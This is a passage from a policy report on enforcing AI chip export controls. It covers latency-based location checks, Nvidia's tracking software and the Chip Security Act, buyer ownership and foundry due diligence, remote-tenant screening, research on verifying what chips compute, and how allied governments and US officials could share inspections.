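| Abu Dhabi | 2,400 km | 16 milliseconds |
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |
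| Hanoi | 130 km | 0.9 milliseconds |

A data centre in Johor can easily respond to a landmark in Singapore within 13 milliseconds over an ordinary connection. Hanoi is much harder because routine network delay could use up the 0.9 milliseconds available. A site there would need a nearby landmark and a good line to it. The method also locates a chip only to within an area. Measurements from one landmark in Singapore would not show whether a chip had moved from Johor to Batam in Indonesia. Chips in either place now need a licence, which might name only one of them.

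In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed the scheme for export controls and argued that governments could start without new hardware. The scheme depends on the chip keeping its key secret, because anyone who extracted the key could respond from another place. It also depends on chips responding. A smuggler will disconnect a stolen chip, but the missing response is useful if BIS knows which chips should be responding. Some chips will stop responding because they have broken down, so a missing response justifies only a visit.

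### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Reuters reported that by December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was operating in, partly from the time it took to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. It would be available first on Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia presents it mainly as a way to monitor the health, power use and inventory of a large fleet of chips.

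BIS learns nothing from optional software about the buyers who decline it, and those are the buyers it most wants to know about. BIS could make the software a condition of a licence, but most sales to allies don't require one, so some members of Congress want a requirement that covers the chip itself.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was not where it should be, that another user had it, or that someone had tampered with it. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study whether to require further security features. Commerce would also recommend how export rules could become more flexible for more countries once chips have such features. This provision matters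 most to allies because it is one of the few proposals that would allow lighter licensing in return for better verification. The requirements may change in the final text of the 2027 defence bill.

Nvidia strongly opposed the idea in 2025. In a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hidden access would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry. China's internet regulator had summoned the company on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, partly because American lawmakers were calling for tracking.

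The objection is right about remote shut-off, since anyone who stole the shut-off key could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. It is much weaker against location checks, in which the chip sends back a signed number that discloses nothing about the user's data and gives nobody control over the machine. Nvidia's own software already does something similar. Any new code on a chip can still contain mistakes, so outside researchers should be able to inspect it.

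Privacy is a smaller problem, because whoever runs the landmarks learns when each chip is online and roughly where it is. A German company might not want an American agency to have that record, but a German agency or an independent body could run the landmarks and report only the chips that failed the location check. Data centres that deliberately stay off the internet, such as military ones, would need visits instead.

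Location checks do not show who is renting a chip, so a chip in Johor that a company in Shenzhen uses all day passes every test in this group.

### Who owns the buyer

The headquarters test depends on finding the buyer's ultimate parent, which can be difficult even in places with good company registers. Megaspeed has its head office in Singapore, but it grew from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole*, which draws on CNN. The Washington research group C4ADS found from corporate records that Alice Huang became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder in March 2023, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026), which aggregates other outlets' reports. US officials suspect Alice Huang of passing information to Beijing, which China denies. Megaspeed says she left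 in August 2025.

An exporter that checked Megaspeed's address would have found a Singapore company, but the company's accounts gave more reason for concern. AP reports that Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and that its revenue rose from nothing to over $294 million. Fast growth is not an offence in this industry, but a seller about to ship billions of dollars' worth of restricted goods could reasonably have asked who the company's lenders and investors were.

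Allied governments often have better evidence than American exporters, for example about who owns a company. EU countries keep registers of the people who ultimately own companies, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to the general public. German officials can consult such a register for their work, while an American exporter may first have to show a legitimate interest.

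### Checking chip designers

Foundries also need to check who the chips they make are for. In October 2024 analysts at TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these dies through intermediaries. If so, Huawei obtained more dies through this gap in customer checks than the estimated number of finished Nvidia processors that were smuggled.

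The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, partly in response to public requests for clearer procedures. The rule's presumption covers logic chips made at roughly 16 nanometres or below, and a foundry can overcome it in three ways.

The attestation from an approved packaging company is the cleverest because it depends on a physical fact, the number of transistors in the finished chip. A foundry makes individual dies and may not know how many of them a customer will combine, but the packager joins them and can count them. BIS set the basic limit at 30 billion transistors for the finished chip, and an H100 has 80 billion. A packager can work out the number from the area of silicon and the density of the process without relying on the customer's word.

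For authorised designers that BIS has not yet approved, the foundry must collect a standard form on the customer's identity and ownership and report the customer's transactions to BIS every quarter. BIS can then compare these customers with its own intelligence, even though the foundry cannot detect a well-prepared front company. Since November 2026, foundries have had to check separately where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and National Law Review advises them to rescreen existing customers on both grounds.

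### Who uses the chips remotely

An exporter that sells to a data centre must be able to give BIS the records of the operator's customer checks. The checks must cover whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of someone in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

The chain from seller to end user can be long. Suppose Dell sells servers to an operator in Norway that rents them to a French tenant. Dell needs the operator's checks on the tenant and its owners, and needs to know whether the tenant trains models for a restricted company. Dell has no contract with the tenant, its owners or the restricted company, and mostly has to rely on what the operator sends.

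If the operator refuses to answer, National Law Review writes, "Silence counts against the seller". The seller is presumed to know unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a careless seller would be safer than a careful one because it would know less. The presumption removes that advantage and gives the seller a commercial reason to refuse business from a data centre that hides its customers.

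Some honest operators also refuse to name their tenants or owners. A Norwegian company may have promised its tenants confidentiality, or may believe that data protection law forbids it to pass on the names of individual owners. Its refusal looks the same on paper as a smuggler's. BIS lets the seller resolve the doubt in other ways but gives little detail on which would be enough. An independent auditor's statement would be a sensible option. The auditor would see the customer list and give the seller only the total computing power that restricted companies use.

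How much screening an operator has to do depends on whether the threshold applies to each restricted company or to all of them combined, which has not been settled. If it applies to each, an operator with 10,000 customers can focus on the few dozen that rent hundreds of chips. Otherwise, the operator has to screen every customer.

These records also go out of date. A tenant can change owners a month after the sale, and the exporter is responsible only for what it knew at the time. BIS could ask large data centres to renew their records every year. At present, it will usually learn of a change from an informant or, if the data centre buys more chips, from the next seller.

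### What the chips compute

BIS already needs to know what chips are used for, because a Chinese company loses the exemption for recommender systems if it trains a chatbot on machines meant for recommendations.

A meter on the power supply could distinguish some kinds of work without reading any data. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups on separate requests. In 2024, Microsoft researchers found that power use in a cluster training large language models could jump by more than a third of the cluster's capacity within two seconds, compared with about 9 per cent in a cluster running finished models.

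That evidence comes from operators who weren't trying to hide anything. Training has also become harder to tell from inference, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers to practice problems, which looks like ordinary use of a finished model. Even telling them apart would not settle the legal question in the recommender case, because companies also train recommender systems. The official needs to know which model the chips trained, and the meter cannot show that.

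Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to answer that harder question in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it is holding.
2. The developer keeps copies of the model from different stages of training, with the data and code it used.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
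4. The developer shows which training run each fingerprint came from, and the inspectors repeat a short stretch of that run to see whether they get the same result.

A developer could not easily invent a false training history, because the stretches the inspectors repeat would not match it. But repeating them is hard in practice, because different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, and over many steps the small errors grow into a different model. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got around this by recording some of the rounding decisions, and reproduced training exactly on three kinds of Nvidia chip for models of up to 117 million parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, over 5,000 times as many, and runs on thousands of chips at once. Nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

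Verification is further along for finished models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a checker can tell whether an operator used the model it declared by rerunning a small sample of the model's answers with the same random settings. With one of their methods, 300 words or word fragments of output were enough to detect a compressed version of that model. But the checker needs the model and the users' questions, which a company would give only to someone it trusted. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues addressed this problem the same year in *Attestable Audits*. They ran safety tests on an openly available Llama model inside a sealed part of a processor, which produced a signed record of the code that ran. A European developer could use the same approach to prove a test result to American officials without showing them the weights.

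Other researchers propose building limits into the chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed that BIS exempt chips with such limits from the licence requirement. Under their "fixed set" design, a chip could exchange data at full speed only with a small group of other chips, chosen in advance. This would prevent a buyer with 75,000 chips from joining them into one large training cluster, a risk that limits on individual chips do not address. In another design, a chip would periodically need a new signed permission to keep working. Nvidia's objection to kill switches applies fully to this design. James Petrie and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general device, a separate processor in a tamper-resistant case that would monitor an AI chip's instructions and data and enforce agreed rules.

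| Approach | What researchers have demonstrated | What remains a design |
|---|---|---|
| Power measurements | Different patterns for training and inference in cooperative data centres | Detection when an operator disguises the work |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Exact repetition for models of up to 117 million parameters | Use on frontier models, with inspectors collecting fingerprints from chips |
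| Repeating a model's answers | Detection of altered models from short samples | A trusted place to run the check on confidential data |
| Sealed tests | Safety tests of an open model | Routine use on a developer's closed frontier model |
| Limits in hardware | Some of the components, such as signing keys | Chips that enforce a maximum cluster size |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining several of these with monitoring devices outside the chips and evidence from staff, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. It adds that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Evidence from staff may be the most useful part in the near future. An engineer who starts a training run knows what it is for, and a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025 would pay whistleblowers who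 report export violations to BIS. For the next few years, an exemption for allies should promise only that officials can check who rents the chips and how many, not what the chips compute.

### What an ally can check and what Washington can

Neither government has all the evidence.

| Question | The ally's government | US officials |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chips arrive? | Can enter the site under its own law and read customs records | Have sellers' reports and serial numbers, but need consent to visit |
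| Did they stay? | Can stop exports, search premises and compare power use | May have location data from the chips, and intelligence |
| Who owns the buyer? | Can read ownership and tax records that are closed to the public | Have licence files, intelligence and leverage over American banks |
| Who uses the chips remotely? | Can order the operator to open its contracts | See what the exporter collected |
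| What do they compute? | Could meter the site and question staff | Little, without a licence condition or the operator's help |

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose who had bought its chips in Malaysia and to share the records of its customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post. His officials had the power to enter every data centre in the country but did not know which ones should contain chips. BIS has been collecting monthly lists for American-owned recipients there since 19 November and could share them.

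A government may also be unwilling to use its powers to enforce another country's rules. Malaysia's ministry said in mid-November that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. By the end of the month, after BIS had imposed the licence requirement, the government had directed data centres with the most advanced chips to follow BIS's rule. It had strong reasons to cooperate. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers estimated about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to pause server shipments to the country.

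European governments have less reason to fear BIS but object more to American inspectors. Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state without permission, so an American officer who inspected a Zurich data centre without Swiss approval could be arrested. An officer checking remote users would also see the customer list of a company that may compete with Amazon or Microsoft. The list might include banks, ministries and hospitals. European companies would worry about what else the US government did with it, and the United States would be unlikely to let German officials see Amazon's customer list.

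Agreements can settle some of this in advance, as they do in the Gulf, where buyers accepted American conditions to get the chips. Germany needs no licence, so it doesn't have that reason to agree. An easier arrangement would be to copy what Britain, France and Germany did for supercomputers in the 1990s, when their own officials checked the machines and sent Washington the results. A German inspector could get a list of serial numbers from BIS, test a random sample on site, and look through the customer records. The inspector could then report how many chips were missing, how much computing power restricted companies were renting, and whether the operator had refused to answer questions. The customer list would stay in Germany. BIS would have to trust the inspector's report, but could ask to send an officer along when the figures didn't match its own.
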